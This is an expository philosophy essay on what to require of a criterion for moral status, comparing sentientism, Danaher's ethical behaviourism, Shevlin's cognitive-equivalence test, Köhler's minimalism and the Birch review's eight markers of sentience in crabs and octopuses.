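# What to Ask of a Criterion for Moral Status: Scientific Applicability, Ethical Justification, and Fit with Intuitions and Practice

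## What a criterion of moral status is and what is asked of it

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it some consideration. Philosophers also speak of moral standing or moral considerability, and *What is sentience?* uses all three terms interchangeably. A being with moral status is called a moral patient. On nearly every current view, ordinary adult humans are moral patients and teacups are not. The disputes concern animals, human embryos, people incapable of consciousness, trees, ecosystems and, more recently, robots. A criterion of moral status is a test for deciding such cases. Proposed criteria include sentience, rationality, life and membership of the human species, and choosing between them depends partly on what we can reasonably require of a criterion.

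### Moral status and full moral status

Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status only if there is some moral reason, for its own sake, to treat it in one way rather than another. Suppose a cook is about to boil a live crab. The crab may belong to a neighbour, or a child at the table may find the sight upsetting. Kant would add that cruelty to animals breeds habits which people then carry over to other human beings. These are all reasons not to boil the crab, but they concern somebody other than the crab. So a person can deny the crab moral status and still accept duties concerning it, such as the duty not to boil a neighbour's property.

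The strength of a reason against harming a being is a poor guide to its moral status. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan hold, on different grounds, that death is very bad for ordinary adult humans but not for most animals. Someone who agrees will think it far worse to kill an adult human than a crab. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this difference could come entirely from what each stands to lose, in which case the two could still have equal moral status.

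Philosophers also disagree somewhat about what moral status is. Utilitarians hold that the best action is the one that produces the most welfare overall, so for them the crab has moral status if its pleasures and pains must be counted in that total. Non-utilitarians think that reasons to act for the crab's sake come before any such total and may conflict with it, and that a person who ignores these reasons wrongs the crab.

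In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) holds that a being has moral status exactly when three conditions are met: it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how to treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. Under the third condition, the neighbour's property rights do not give the crab moral status, because an obligation to spare the crab because of those rights is based on the neighbour's interests.

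DeGrazia includes the first condition because one can act for a being's sake only if things can go well or badly from its standpoint. But anyone who believes that a mountain or an old tree matters for its own sake must then either say that it has interests or reject the analysis. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) accept that shrines and other sacred objects lack moral status, since they think these objects give people reasons only through the interests of those who revere them. The encyclopedia's definition does not settle whether moral status requires interests, so it is the safer starting point for comparing criteria whose defenders disagree on that question.

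Many philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees. People commonly ascribe the highest degree, full moral status, to all ordinary adult humans. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers describes a being with full moral status as mattering as much as ordinary humans do, and in the same way, while a being with partial moral status matters to some extent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the main component of full moral status is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. The presumption can be overridden only in rare circumstances, perhaps when a very large number of lives are at stake, and even then there is something to regret. Some considerations don't count against the presumption at all, such as the pleasure somebody would get from killing a person. Some authors add strong reasons to help beings with full moral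 status and to treat them fairly, whereas a farmer need not worry about fairness when dividing food between cows and chickens.

No status ranks higher than full moral status, so all who have it have it equally. Not everyone ranks moral statuses this way. Kant and the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan hold that these protections are the only moral status, and DeGrazia leans towards a view on which persons have rights on top of a moral status that they share with every sentient animal. On any of these views, whether the crab counts at all is a separate question from how much protection it has.

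### Consciousness and sentience

Most proposals about what could give a crab moral status appeal to its mind, and often to whether it has experiences. A being is phenomenally conscious when, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that being. DeGrazia doubts that anyone can break the concept down further, so he points to what people have while awake or dreaming and lack in dreamless sleep or under a general anaesthetic. Seeing a patch of green is a conscious experience, and Chalmers also includes the experience of thinking. Views that tie moral status to consciousness usually refer to the capacity for it, so people keep their moral status during dreamless sleep.

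Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. DeGrazia takes this broadly, counting satisfaction, frustration and any form of caring as well as bodily pleasure and pain. A crab that saw the steam and felt the warmth of the pot, but could never mind or enjoy anything, would be conscious but not sentient. In *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, DeGrazia raises the possibility that some actual creatures are like this. Chalmers imagines a human-like being, the philosophical Vulcan, who consciously perceives, thinks and pursues projects but never feels joy or suffering. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel, and concludes that moral status does not require sentience in this sense.

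Authors do not all use "sentience" in this sense. Chalmers notes that it sometimes means consciousness in general, sometimes feelings of pleasure and suffering in particular, and sometimes mere responsiveness to stimuli, with or without experience. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, uses it for the capacity to have any conscious experience. A Vulcan is therefore sentient for Kammerer but not for DeGrazia, and if both wrote that sentient beings matter, they would be making claims about different sets of beings.

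"Desire" is similarly ambiguous. DeGrazia and Millum hold that desiring something involves a tendency to feel satisfied when one gets it and frustrated when one does not, so only sentient beings can have desires. Kammerer prefers to define desire by its functional role in an animal's mind, whether or not the animal feels anything. Whether desire is a rival to sentience as a criterion depends on which definition one adopts.

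Sentientism is the view that all and only sentient individuals have moral status. Its defenders disagree about why sentience confers moral status. Some say that consciousness is valuable to whoever has it, and others say that sentience brings the capacity for welfare. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025) defends a third answer, that sentience gives its possessor an actual level of welfare.

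Some looser claims are also called sentientism. In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) objects that his critic Leonard Dung defends only "weak" sentientism, on which phenomenal consciousness sometimes contributes in its own right to moral status or value. "Strong" sentientism adds that nothing else does. Kammerer himself argues against "distinctive" sentientism, the view that conscious states have a special significance that their closest unconscious counterparts lack. If two crabs are alike in nearly everything, but one feels the scald and the other merely registers the damage, distinctive sentientism implies that the first matters much more than the second. Weak sentientism has almost no implications for the comparison, so it would be little help in deciding how to treat them.

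### Ground, marker and criterion

Even if sentience is what matters, the cook still has to find out whether the crab is sentient. In *What Matters for Moral Status*, a paper on how one could recognise a robot as a moral patient, Danaher distinguishes three issues in any such debate and says people often conflate them.

The ground of moral status is the property that gives a being that status. Suppose it is sentience. A marker is an observable feature that people take as a sign that the ground is present. DeGrazia and Millum cite fish, which show signs of pain when experimenters put a noxious chemical on their lips and fewer signs after a dose of morphine. If crabs reacted to a scald and to a painkiller in the same way, somebody would still have to decide whether that is enough to infer that crabs feel pain. That person would also have to decide whether the argument runs by analogy with humans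 or by asking what best explains the behaviour, and how great the risk is of reading too much into it.

A dispute about Danaher's position shows how easily the ground of moral status is confused with the evidence for it. Danaher defends "ethical behaviourism", the view that if an entity behaves roughly like another whose moral status is beyond doubt, that is enough to justify believing that it has moral status too. Sven Nyholm objected that what ultimately matters is what the entity feels. Danaher replies that he can agree, since feeling may well be the ground and he claims only that behaviour is the best evidence of it. Jilles Smids, another critic, argues that nobody can choose the evidence without some view about the ground, and Danaher concedes this. For example, someone who thinks that pain matters would look at whether a crab recoils from hot water, while someone who took rationality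 to be the ground would test whether it can solve a puzzle.

People can also agree on what grounds moral status and on the evidence, yet disagree about the inference. Henry Shevlin, whom Danaher is writing against, imagines a deep-sea slug that behaves as if in pain because of mechanisms in its skin rather than a central nervous system. Shevlin thinks the lack of a central nervous system defeats the slug's claim to moral status. Danaher admits that most people would hesitate to grant the slug moral status, but he doubts that they have good reason to hesitate.

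Finally, a criterion is the test people use in practice. Often the test is just whether a being has the ground, but it can be something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a position on which being human is a criterion but not a ground. On this position, some humans lack the capacity that grounds full moral status, but everyone should treat all humans as having it. The argument is that society needs a simple, stable test that is hard to misread, because if people could set the threshold themselves, some would set it too high and mistreat vulnerable humans who do have full moral status.

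Many philosophers ignore the distinction in their wording. Mary Anne Warren, in a passage that Lovering quotes, writes of properties that one can use "as a criterion of moral status" and means the properties that confer it. The distinction matters when assessing objections. If nobody can tell whether crabs are sentient, cooks cannot use sentience as a test for how to treat them, but sentience may still be the right ground for moral status.

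### Three demands on a criterion

Three demands recur in arguments for and against particular criteria. They come from separate debates, and no single author seems to have drawn up the list.

Applicability is the demand that people can use the criterion on present scientific knowledge. A criterion on which a being matters if it has an immaterial soul fails, because no observation of the crab would count for or against its having one. The demand is at work in Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*. Levy grants that there is better evidence than most people suppose for consciousness in arthropods, the group to which insects and crabs belong, but he finds scepticism still "intellectually respectable". He therefore suggests resting moral standing on mental states that leave less room for doubt. (Whether ignorance of this kind is a fair objection to a criterion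 is itself in dispute.)

The justification requirement is that there be a good ethical reason why the property in question confers moral status. "Has ten legs" is an easy criterion to apply to a crab, but no one could explain why the legs should matter. DeGrazia and Millum make the same objection to species membership. Every human belongs to the kind *Homo sapiens*, but also to the primates, the mammals and the vertebrates, and DeGrazia and Millum consider it arbitrary to pick out one biological kind as morally important. *Artificial Persons* (2026) also requires that the property be weighty enough for the status it is supposed to support.

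Fit requires the criterion's verdicts to agree with moral intuitions and social practice. John Locke defined a person as a being that can reason and think of itself as the same being at different times. Personhood in this sense fails as a requirement for moral status because it excludes newborn babies.

Intuition and practice sometimes conflict. For example, a cook who boils crabs every week may still stop a child from pulling the legs off one. It is also unclear how much authority intuitions have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, some philosophers would not let any argument shake the conviction that it is terribly wrong to subject a person who cannot consent to painful and dangerous experiments. A common method is reflective equilibrium, in which one revises principles, judgments about cases, or both until they cohere.

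Sentience has seemed to meet all of these demands at once, which largely explains its popularity. Its justification seems to require no moral theory. Kammerer, who ultimately rejects sentience as a ground, explains that a person in pain can tell that it is bad just by attending to it, and it seems to follow that the same feeling would be bad in anyone else. Other convictions about value seem less secure. He notes that most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing intrinsically wrong with slavery.

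Sentience also seems applicable as a criterion, because it replaces a moral question with one that looks factual. Instead of asking what we owe to crabs, we ask whether they can feel pain, which seems like something biologists could settle by studying behaviour, nervous systems and evolutionary history.

Sentience fits common intuitions in that it includes newborns, cats and people with severe cognitive disabilities, and excludes cars and paintings. It also helps explain why hardly anyone worries about what happens in a patient's brain during surgery as long as the anaesthetic prevents any experience of pain. Kammerer adds that the European Union's Lisbon Treaty and the animal welfare strategy of the World Organisation for Animal Health both rest on the assumption that sentience makes a fundamental difference to moral status. Sentience fits intuitions about who has any moral status much better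 than intuitions about who has full moral status. Most people ascribe full moral status to infants but not to most animals, and sentience cannot explain the difference by itself because both have it.

Kammerer calls sentience a "magic bullet" because of this apparent success, borrowing the phrase from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. He also calls it a black box, since people rely on it to settle moral questions while disagreeing about what it is and which creatures have it. He argues that the introspective certainty about pain loses its authority if the mind is wholly material. In that case, he thinks, either consciousness differs greatly from how it seems to the person who has it, or phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, a view called illusionism.

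## The demand that a criterion can be applied

The demand that a criterion be applicable can mean three things. First, it can mean that the property must be knowable in principle, so that some possible observation would count for or against a being's having it. The presence of an immaterial soul is not knowable even in principle. Second, it can mean that present methods must be good enough to detect the property. The sentience of crabs may well be knowable in principle, but present methods leave it open. Third, it can mean that people must be able to detect the property in time for the decision they face. A laboratory test that takes a week would not help a cook who is about to boil a crab.

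Dung (2022), in *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status*, calls a criterion useless unless people can find out, with the time and resources they actually have, whether a being satisfies it. People raise different kinds of doubt about whether sentience can be detected, and an argument that starts with one kind and ends with another changes the subject. A biologist who finds the evidence about insects thin is doubting present methods, and better ones might satisfy her. A philosopher who brings up zombies, imaginary beings that look and act exactly like humans but have no experiences, raises a doubt that better methods would not remove, because a zombie would pass every test that a human passes.

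### The epistemic objection

Dung finds versions of the same argument in several authors and calls it the "epistemic objection." He defines "sentience" as the capacity for any conscious experience, but the argument is the same if the term covers only experiences that feel good or bad.

1. At present, nobody can reliably tell which animals and machines are sentient.
2. People have to decide now which of these beings have moral status.
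3. Nobody can use a criterion in practice without being able to tell reliably which beings meet it.
4. So, for the time being, people need a criterion other than sentience.

The first premise is supported mostly by how much those who study the question disagree. Some restrict consciousness to humans and perhaps apes, others include many invertebrates, and a few attribute it to everything. New data probably won't settle the matter soon, since they also disagree about what consciousness is and how to study it. The second premise rests on what is at stake. If crabs are moral patients, cooks may be doing them grave harm every day. Engineers who lack an account of moral status can't know how close they are to building a machine that has it.

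Dung counts the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins among those who argue in this way, at least implicitly. Dawkins calls investigating animal consciousness "the most difficult of all biological problems" and wants animal welfare science to proceed without it. She holds that, roughly, an animal fares well if it is healthy and has what it wants. Vets can test an animal's health, and its choices reveal its preferences, whether or not it feels anything.

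The objection is weakest at its last step. People may badly need a usable criterion, but that is not evidence that one exists. Anyone who proposes a substitute still has to explain why the beings it selects are the ones that matter, which is where Dung's reply begins.

### Dung's reply

Anyone who rejects sentience as a criterion must hold either that sentience is not the ground of moral status, or that it is the ground but people should use some other test. Dung argues that ignorance about who is sentient supports neither claim.

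To find out whether sentience grounds moral status, philosophers typically imagine two nearly identical cases, only one of which involves consciousness, and ask whether that difference matters morally. They can do this with two imaginary crabs without knowing anything about real ones. Dung compares sentience with the chemistry of water. Water would still be H2O even if chemists could not test most samples. He thinks the comparison even overstates how much detection matters, because chemists had to analyse some water to learn its composition, whereas the thought experiment requires no confirmed case of a sentient animal. So it is coherent, though unfortunate, that people might never know which beings have moral status.

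Suppose, then, that sentience is the ground of moral status, and somebody proposes a different test, such as whether an animal will give up food to avoid an electric shock. If this behaviour reliably goes together with sentience, people can use it to detect sentience, and the objection's first premise is false. If it doesn't, it doesn't reliably go together with moral status either, because we are supposing that all and only sentient beings have moral status. The test would then be easy to carry out but wouldn't help the cook work out what he owes the crab. The same dilemma applies to any substitute. Dung thinks that if science turned out to be unable to detect sentience, the rational response would be despair rather than a change of criterion.

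The argument also applies to grounds of moral status other than sentience. If rationality were the ground, any usable test would have to test for rationality, however hard rationality is to detect. Dung concludes that ethicists should work out what grounds moral status without worrying about whether anyone can apply the answer.

The reply is conditional, though. Dung says openly that he assumes the sentientist premise, which he thinks rests mainly on a deep-seated intuition. Suppose a cook is unsure of that premise and thinks that moral status might depend either on sentience or on having desires, understood as states that need not involve feeling. If biologists can establish that crabs have such desires, the cook has some reason to spare the crab, whether or not it has experiences. Dung accepts that uncertainty about the ground of moral status favours criteria that don't refer to sentience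 alone. He adds that a criterion designed to suit every theory of the ground would have to track sentience among other things, and so would presuppose that sentience is detectable. That seems right, but the cook's reason depends only on the chance that desires matter, and the fact that desires are easier to detect doesn't make that more likely.

Dung thinks people can still act sensibly on partial evidence. One method is a precautionary rule, proposed by Jonathan Birch in 2017, that animal protection law should cover a whole biological order once there is sufficient evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience in any species of that order. Another method, which Dung takes from Kai Chan, is to weight a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient. Someone who thinks crabs have a 20 per cent chance of being sentient would give a crab's suffering a fifth of the weight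 it would have if its sentience were certain. Dung recommends using a rule like Birch's to decide which beings to consider, and one like Chan's to decide how much each should count.

Neither method requires anyone to know which beings are sentient, so both relax the objection's third premise. But Chan's method requires numerical probabilities, and the evidence Dung cites mostly supports rankings. For instance, he points out that a generally intelligent machine that uses language is a better candidate for sentience than a chess computer from 1990. Two people can agree on that ranking and still put the language-using machine's probability of sentience at 1 per cent and 50 per cent, which would give its interests very different weights. Birch's rule doesn't require a probability, but someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

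### Standards that nobody can follow

Dung's position allows that we might never find out who matters morally. Some people see this as a fault in the theory. They would argue that morality is supposed to guide action, so a moral standard that nobody can follow is defective.

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, comes close to this view when he discusses zombies. He appeals to the principle that ought implies can: nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. He argues that only outward signs could confirm or rule out experiences in others, so consciousness can be a practicable ground of moral status only if people define it in terms of behaviour. In a note he adds that everyone should be more sceptical of theories that rest moral status on properties that are very hard to know. He rejects versions of sentientism on which a being could be sentient without any outward sign of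 it, and he thinks souls raise the same problem. This position is stronger than his official one, which concerns only the evidence for moral status.

"Ought implies can" is too weak to support his conclusion, because the cook can leave the crab out of the pot whether or not he can find out what it feels. The argument needs the stronger principle that nobody has a duty they could not know about, and even that principle concerns duty and blame, not moral status. Before anyone knew about germs, surgeons who operated with unwashed hands infected their patients. We may excuse them, and perhaps even deny that they broke any duty, but the infections were just as bad for the patients, which is why the discovery of germs gave surgeons a reason to wash. Similarly, if biologists one day establish that crabs feel pain, the natural conclusion will be that crabs had mattered all along.

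The complaint is stronger against properties that are unknowable in principle. Moral status involves reasons to act for a being's sake, and some philosophers think that nothing can be a reason unless somebody could in principle be guided by it. On their view, a property that no possible observation could reveal gives nobody a reason, so it cannot ground moral status. This argument is weak against sentience because each of us can detect our own. Detecting sentience in crabs and machines is hard because of the limits of present methods, and those limits are no reason to think that sentience is the wrong ground.

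The debate about utilitarianism distinguishes a standard of right action, which is an account of what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which is the method people use to choose. Many utilitarians believe that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, but advise against calculating welfare before every act, because people who tried would be slow and would tend to favour themselves. People do better by keeping promises and telling the truth as a rule. The ground of moral status resembles the standard, and the criterion resembles the procedure. Utilitarians also judge the procedure by the standard, since they think these rules are good only because following them produces more welfare. To that extent, the comparison supports Dung, who holds that a criterion has to be judged by reference to the ground.

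But a decision procedure can be good without being accurate in every case. A rule that cooks must stun every crustacean before boiling it, for example, does not test for sentience. It could still be worth having if half of all crustacean species felt nothing, provided that stunning is a small burden on cooks and being boiled alive is very bad for the rest. Dung's dilemma sorts criteria by whether they reliably track sentience, which the stunning rule would do poorly. Yet he can hardly object to the rule, since the precautionary rule he takes from Birch is of the same kind. A safer version of his conclusion is that people who think sentience is the ground of moral status must defend any criterion by what its use does for sentient beings.

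### Ethical behaviourism

Danaher uses behaviour as a substitute for a direct test of sentience. He argues that a robot should have the same moral status as the accepted moral patients it consistently behaves like. He introduces this criterion with a case from October 2017, when Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanlike robot from Hanson Robotics, and critics ridiculed the decision. Danaher does not argue that Sophia deserved citizenship, but uses the case to ask how we should settle such questions.

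Danaher argues that we have no access to the properties that might ground moral status except through behaviour. We cannot inspect another person's pain. Neuroscientists learn that a pattern of brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in a scanner what they feel. Danaher therefore counts brain activity as behaviour in a broad sense, along with everything else an outsider can observe, but he thinks ordinary behaviour comes first as evidence.

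He then asks for consistency. Suppose we believe that we have duties to dogs because they yelp and recoil when something hurts them. If a robot yelps and recoils in the same way, we must either accept similar duties to the robot or stop relying on this behaviour as evidence about dogs. If we stop, we will need to rely on some other behaviour, and we will then have to accept similar duties to any robot that displays it.

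Danaher answers the natural objection that a robot might be faking by arguing that its further behaviour would settle the matter, as it would for a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. You can conclude that the friend was pretending if you see him running and jumping the next day, but you have no grounds for disbelief if he limps everywhere and complains to everyone. Danaher also imagines someone learning that their spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology, and thinks it would take remarkable cruelty to withdraw the spouse's moral status on hearing this. The example makes a persuasive case that being made of silicon doesn't rule out moral status, but a weaker case that behaviour is enough for it, because most readers will go on believing that the spouse has a mind, and that belief may explain their reaction.

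Danaher allows that sentience may be the ground of moral status, but he recommends behaviour as the criterion because it respects the limits of what we can know. Dung therefore applies his dilemma to Danaher too. If the behaviour is reliable evidence of sentience, then sentience is accessible. Danaher could accept this. He would lose an argument against using sentience as a criterion but keep his view about how to detect it.

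The view is also harder to apply than it first seems. Danaher leaves open which behaviours count and how extensively a being must display them. A high threshold would require a robot to match a competent adult human, and a low one only a chicken or a mouse. Observers can test a robot against either threshold, but they cannot determine by observation which one to use. Danaher notes that many philosophers consider it worse to exclude a being that deserves moral concern than to include one that does not. This favours the low threshold, which he thought robots might meet soon if they did not already.

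### Cognitive equivalence

*How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?* (Shevlin 2021) considers five possible tests for whether an artificial system is a moral patient: intuitive judgments, intelligence, desires together with autonomous behaviour, evidence of sentience, and behavioural equivalence. Shevlin thinks behavioural equivalence is the best starting point but amends it. Under his "cognitive equivalence strategy", an artificial system is a moral patient to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with beings we already consider moral patients, such as nonhuman animals.

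The mechanisms Shevlin has in mind include memory for particular past events, the ability to represent one's own mental states, and an internal system that registers events as desirable or undesirable. Danaher reports that Shevlin gives these as illustrations and doesn't insist on an exact list. An investigator would still observe a system's behaviour, but would also ask what internal processes produce it. Danaher finds three objections to his own view in Shevlin's paper.

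The behavioural test may leave out beings that it should include. It relies on comparison with humans and animals, so explorers who met a creature that behaved like neither would have to suspend judgment. Danaher answers that this is a fault only if there is good non-behavioural evidence that the creature has moral status, and he doubts that such evidence is ever reliable. But Smids (2020), in *Danaher’s Ethical Behaviourism*, gives a case that raises the problem without non-behavioural evidence. Suppose a robot dog has gained moral status by acting like a dog. Engineers then put the same processing capacities into a robot that finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it, and wags its tail at kind words. The new robot doesn't behave enough like any one animal for the comparison to work, yet it has whatever property gave the robot dog its status.

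Smids concludes that we should infer whatever property best explains the behaviour instead of looking for a match. Danaher's reply to Shevlin allows such inferences, so Danaher can include the mixed robot, but he then relies on explanation rather than resemblance. Shevlin's own strategy offers little help with an alien creature whose mechanisms are unfamiliar, because it too begins from beings we already accept.

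A more practical worry is that a criterion can be gamed. If regulators announced that consistent approach and avoidance would count as evidence of desires, an engineer could build a machine that approached and avoided things consistently and did little else. Danaher admits the danger but thinks every test is open to it. People have beaten lie detectors by controlling their breathing and clenching their muscles, and some can mislead brain scans by how they direct their attention. He recommends using many different tests and revising them over time. Shevlin himself describes gaming as a broader problem for theories that identify the relevant capacity by a specific behaviour or type of information processing.

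Machines, unlike crabs, can be built to pass tests for pain, so a test that works tolerably well for crabs may be useless for machines. A test of mechanisms may be harder to game than a test of behaviour. An engineer who had to reproduce an animal's memory, system of valuation and awareness of its own states, as well as its movements, would have built much of what the test was meant to find.

Shevlin's remaining objection concerns a sea slug whose pain behaviour comes only from mechanisms in its skin. He also cites experiments on decapitated and decerebrated animals, which can still behave in fairly sophisticated ways. Danaher argues that dismissing the slug's behaviour because of its anatomy assumes that cognitive mechanisms matter more than behaviour, which is the point in dispute. He adds that people with congenital hydrocephalus lack some of the brain structures that most of us have,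 yet some of them behave more or less normally. He can't accept that their anatomy should count against their moral status.

Danaher also denies that behavioural evidence can be separated from evidence about the brain. Nobody could work out what a region of the cortex does just by looking at slices of it. Scientists learned by observing that people with damage to one area stopped forming long-term memories and that people with damage to another became impulsive. Even now they test working memory by giving people tasks. "It's behaviour all the way down", Danaher writes, though he finds this somewhat paradoxical, because we also need assumptions about the mind to make sense of behaviour. He suspects that people first connected mind and behaviour through their own experience.

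Danaher may well be right that the evidence began with behaviour, but it doesn't follow that behavioural evidence should always override other evidence. People could once judge heat only by touch, and they must have trusted early thermometers partly because the readings matched what they felt. Today, if bathwater feels hot to a cold hand but the thermometer shows that it is lukewarm, we believe the thermometer. We could come to use knowledge of mechanisms to correct behavioural evidence in the same way, and the sea slug may be a case where we should. In a note, Shevlin suggests that Danaher might accept mechanistic explanations and merely restate them as predictions about behaviour. In that case the two would disagree little, but "ethical behaviourism" would be a misleading name.

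### Claims of neutrality about the ground

Ethical behaviourism would be especially useful if people could apply it without first agreeing on what grounds moral status. Danaher originally called his argument "strictly agnostic" on that question, but Smids argues that it cannot be agnostic.

His reason is that observers have to infer sentience, or some other property, from behaviour and then infer moral status from that property. When a dog screams and shrinks from a blow, the hypothesis that it feels pain explains what it does, but the hypothesis that it has moral status doesn't, because moral status doesn't cause screaming. Danaher himself depends on some view of what the property could be. He says, surely correctly, that a robot need not sweat to have moral status, but his only reason for ignoring sweat is that it isn't a sign of anything that could plausibly ground moral status.

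Having conceded this, Danaher claims only relative neutrality in his later paper. He says that if moral status is grounded in some mental property, behavioural equivalence will be evidence for that property, whichever it is. This works for a robot that behaves like a human being in every respect, because it would show signs of sentience, desire and rationality. It doesn't work for a partial match, such as a crab that recoils from hot water but cannot solve a puzzle, and most disputed animals and machines are partial matches.

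Smids also denies that behaviour should be decisive. If a robot dog screams and flees when someone kicks it, it may feel pain, or its designers may just have built it to act as if it did. Smids finds the second explanation far more plausible. He says that nobody currently knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and that the feeling would add nothing to the robot's outward behaviour. The robot also has no nerves, whereas real dogs share an evolutionary ancestry and much of the relevant anatomy with us. Smids argues that knowledge of a thing's origins and construction is evidence too, and that ignoring it would be irresponsible. He doesn't claim that a manufactured being could never be sentient.

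Danaher could reply that his broad sense of "behaviour" already covers observable facts about construction. But he also says that behaviour in the ordinary sense takes priority when it conflicts with those facts, and the robot dog seems to be a case where it shouldn't. Smids thinks that ethical behaviourism works for human beings, because once we have seen enough to know that we are dealing with a human, we don't need a theory of what grounds moral status to settle whether they have it. This is some reassurance, but people rarely need a criterion for other adult humans.

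### Conditions that require no view about minds

A bolder way to make moral status easy to detect would be to find a sufficient condition for granting it that doesn't commit anyone to a theory of mind. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, calls this approach "minimalism" and sets two requirements for such a condition. People must be able to know that a being meets the condition without knowing whether it has a mind, and the condition must have plausible implications for particular cases without relying on any theory of mind. He argues that conditions that meet the first requirement fail the second, unless we radically revise common views about who has moral status.

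Köhler takes ethical behaviourism as his main example and reads literally Danaher's statement that what goes on "on the inside" does not matter ethically. His first test is a thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block. A human being can receive and produce only finitely many distinguishable inputs and outputs in a lifetime, so in principle someone could list them all. Suppose an engineer stores your list on a chip and lets the chip control a body like yours. This "Blockhead twin" would behave just as you do by looking up each response. If a boulder were about to crush either you or your twin, Köhler thinks it obvious that a rescuer should save you, and that the best explanation is that the twin has no mind.

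Danaher can answer that "behaviour" in his sense includes the workings of the brain, and nothing in the twin works like a brain. Köhler accepts this but points out that the beings that qualify for moral status are then exactly those that have minds according to functionalism. Functionalism is the theory that mental states consist in their causal relations to inputs, outputs and one another.

So Köhler tests the amended view on a case that divides people over functionalism. Each adult on Earth receives a telephone and a list of instructions, and does the job of one neuron by calling certain numbers whenever certain others call. Köhler notes that there are too few people for this. The network controls a robot that behaves much as a human does. Many people find it incredible that this "Global Brain" has a mind, and Köhler expects them to say that it has no moral status either. Functionalists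 reply that the system only seems mindless because it is so large, and that a microbe travelling through a human brain would be just as doubtful that the brain had a mind. If they convince you, you will probably also start to think that shutting down the Global Brain would be seriously wrong.

The reverse happens with teleo-functionalism, which holds that having a mind depends partly on an evolutionary history that selected for mental states. On this theory, Data, the android in *Star Trek*, has no mind, no matter how human his behavior is. Someone who accepts this will probably also deny him the moral status of a human being. In each case, a person's opinion about the being's moral status follows from their opinion about whether it has a mind. Köhler makes the same argument against theories that base moral status on our relations with a being.

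Köhler's evidence consists of reactions he expects readers to share, and he doesn't test how many people have them. His argument also doesn't apply to Danaher's view if ethical behaviourism is only a claim about evidence, as Danaher says it is. Köhler notes that a view on which behaviour is merely fallible evidence of moral status would not be minimalist, because it relies on a link between behaviour and minds.

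He also sets aside minimalist views, on which far more things have moral status than most people believe. One such view holds that being alive is enough. A biologist can usually tell within minutes that an oak or a colony of bacteria is alive, without any opinion about consciousness. If being alive were enough for moral status, the cook would know at once that the crab has it, and that the yeast in his bread dough has it too.

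## How sentience is assessed on present science

Finding out whether a crab is sentient takes much longer than finding out whether it is alive, and may yield only a grade of evidence. The British government commissioned a review of such evidence from the London School of Economics. The resulting report, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), draws on more than 300 studies of cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. It defines sentience as the capacity to have feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, but concentrates on pain and distress because animal welfare law is mainly concerned with these.

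### Eight markers of sentience

With mammals, researchers can rely on similarity to the human brain. All mammals have a neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that scientists connect most closely with human experience, and birds have a structure with similar connections. Fish have nothing that closely resembles it, and more than 500 million years of evolution separate invertebrates from us. Birch and colleagues don't conclude from these differences that invertebrates feel nothing, since octopuses can see even though their eyes are organised very differently from those of mammals. The reviewers therefore consider behaviour alongside the nervous system.

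Much behaviour that looks like pain is only reflex. People who touch a hot stove start to pull their hand away before they feel any pain, so a similar jerk in a crab shows only nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli. In 1991, a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics proposed criteria that included whether an animal's response was similar to a human's and whether it persisted. Birch and colleagues consider these tests too easy to pass. Even jellyfish, which have no central nervous system, can become more sensitive to a stimulus they have met before. Another criterion, the presence of opioid receptors, was too narrow because an invertebrate might regulate pain with other chemicals.

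The reviewers therefore drew up eight markers of their own, which they call criteria. The table shows how confident they are that octopuses and true crabs have each one.

| Marker | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| Receptors for harmful stimuli (nociceptors) | very high | high |
| Brain regions that combine information from different senses | very high | very high |
| Nerve pathways from the receptors to those regions | high | low |
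| Responses to harm that drugs or the animal's own neurotransmitters alter as if they were altering pain | high | very high |
| Trade-offs between a threat and a reward | medium | low |
| Flexible protection of an injured place, such as guarding or rubbing it | very high | very high |
| Learning to associate harm with a neutral signal, or learning new ways to avoid it | very high | high |
| Valuing a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured | high | very low |

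"Very high" means that the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" means that the reviewers are convinced although some doubt remains. The lower grades mean that the evidence is thin or poor, not that the animal probably lacks the marker. Crabs are graded "very low" in the last row because the reviewers found no evidence that any decapod values painkillers when injured, not because injured crabs were found to ignore them.

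Birch and colleagues grade the evidence that an animal is sentient by counting the markers rated high or very high. Seven or eight amount to very strong evidence, five or six to strong evidence, three or four to substantial evidence, and two to some evidence. If an animal has one or none, its sentience is unknown, or unlikely if good studies show that it lacks the others. Octopuses score seven and true crabs five. Squid and cuttlefish score four, and clawed lobsters and crayfish three. Nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, the family that includes the farmed king prawn, score only one, mostly because hardly anyone has studied them. As a check on the scheme, Birch and colleagues note that laboratory rats would show all eight markers and that sea anemones would not convincingly show any.

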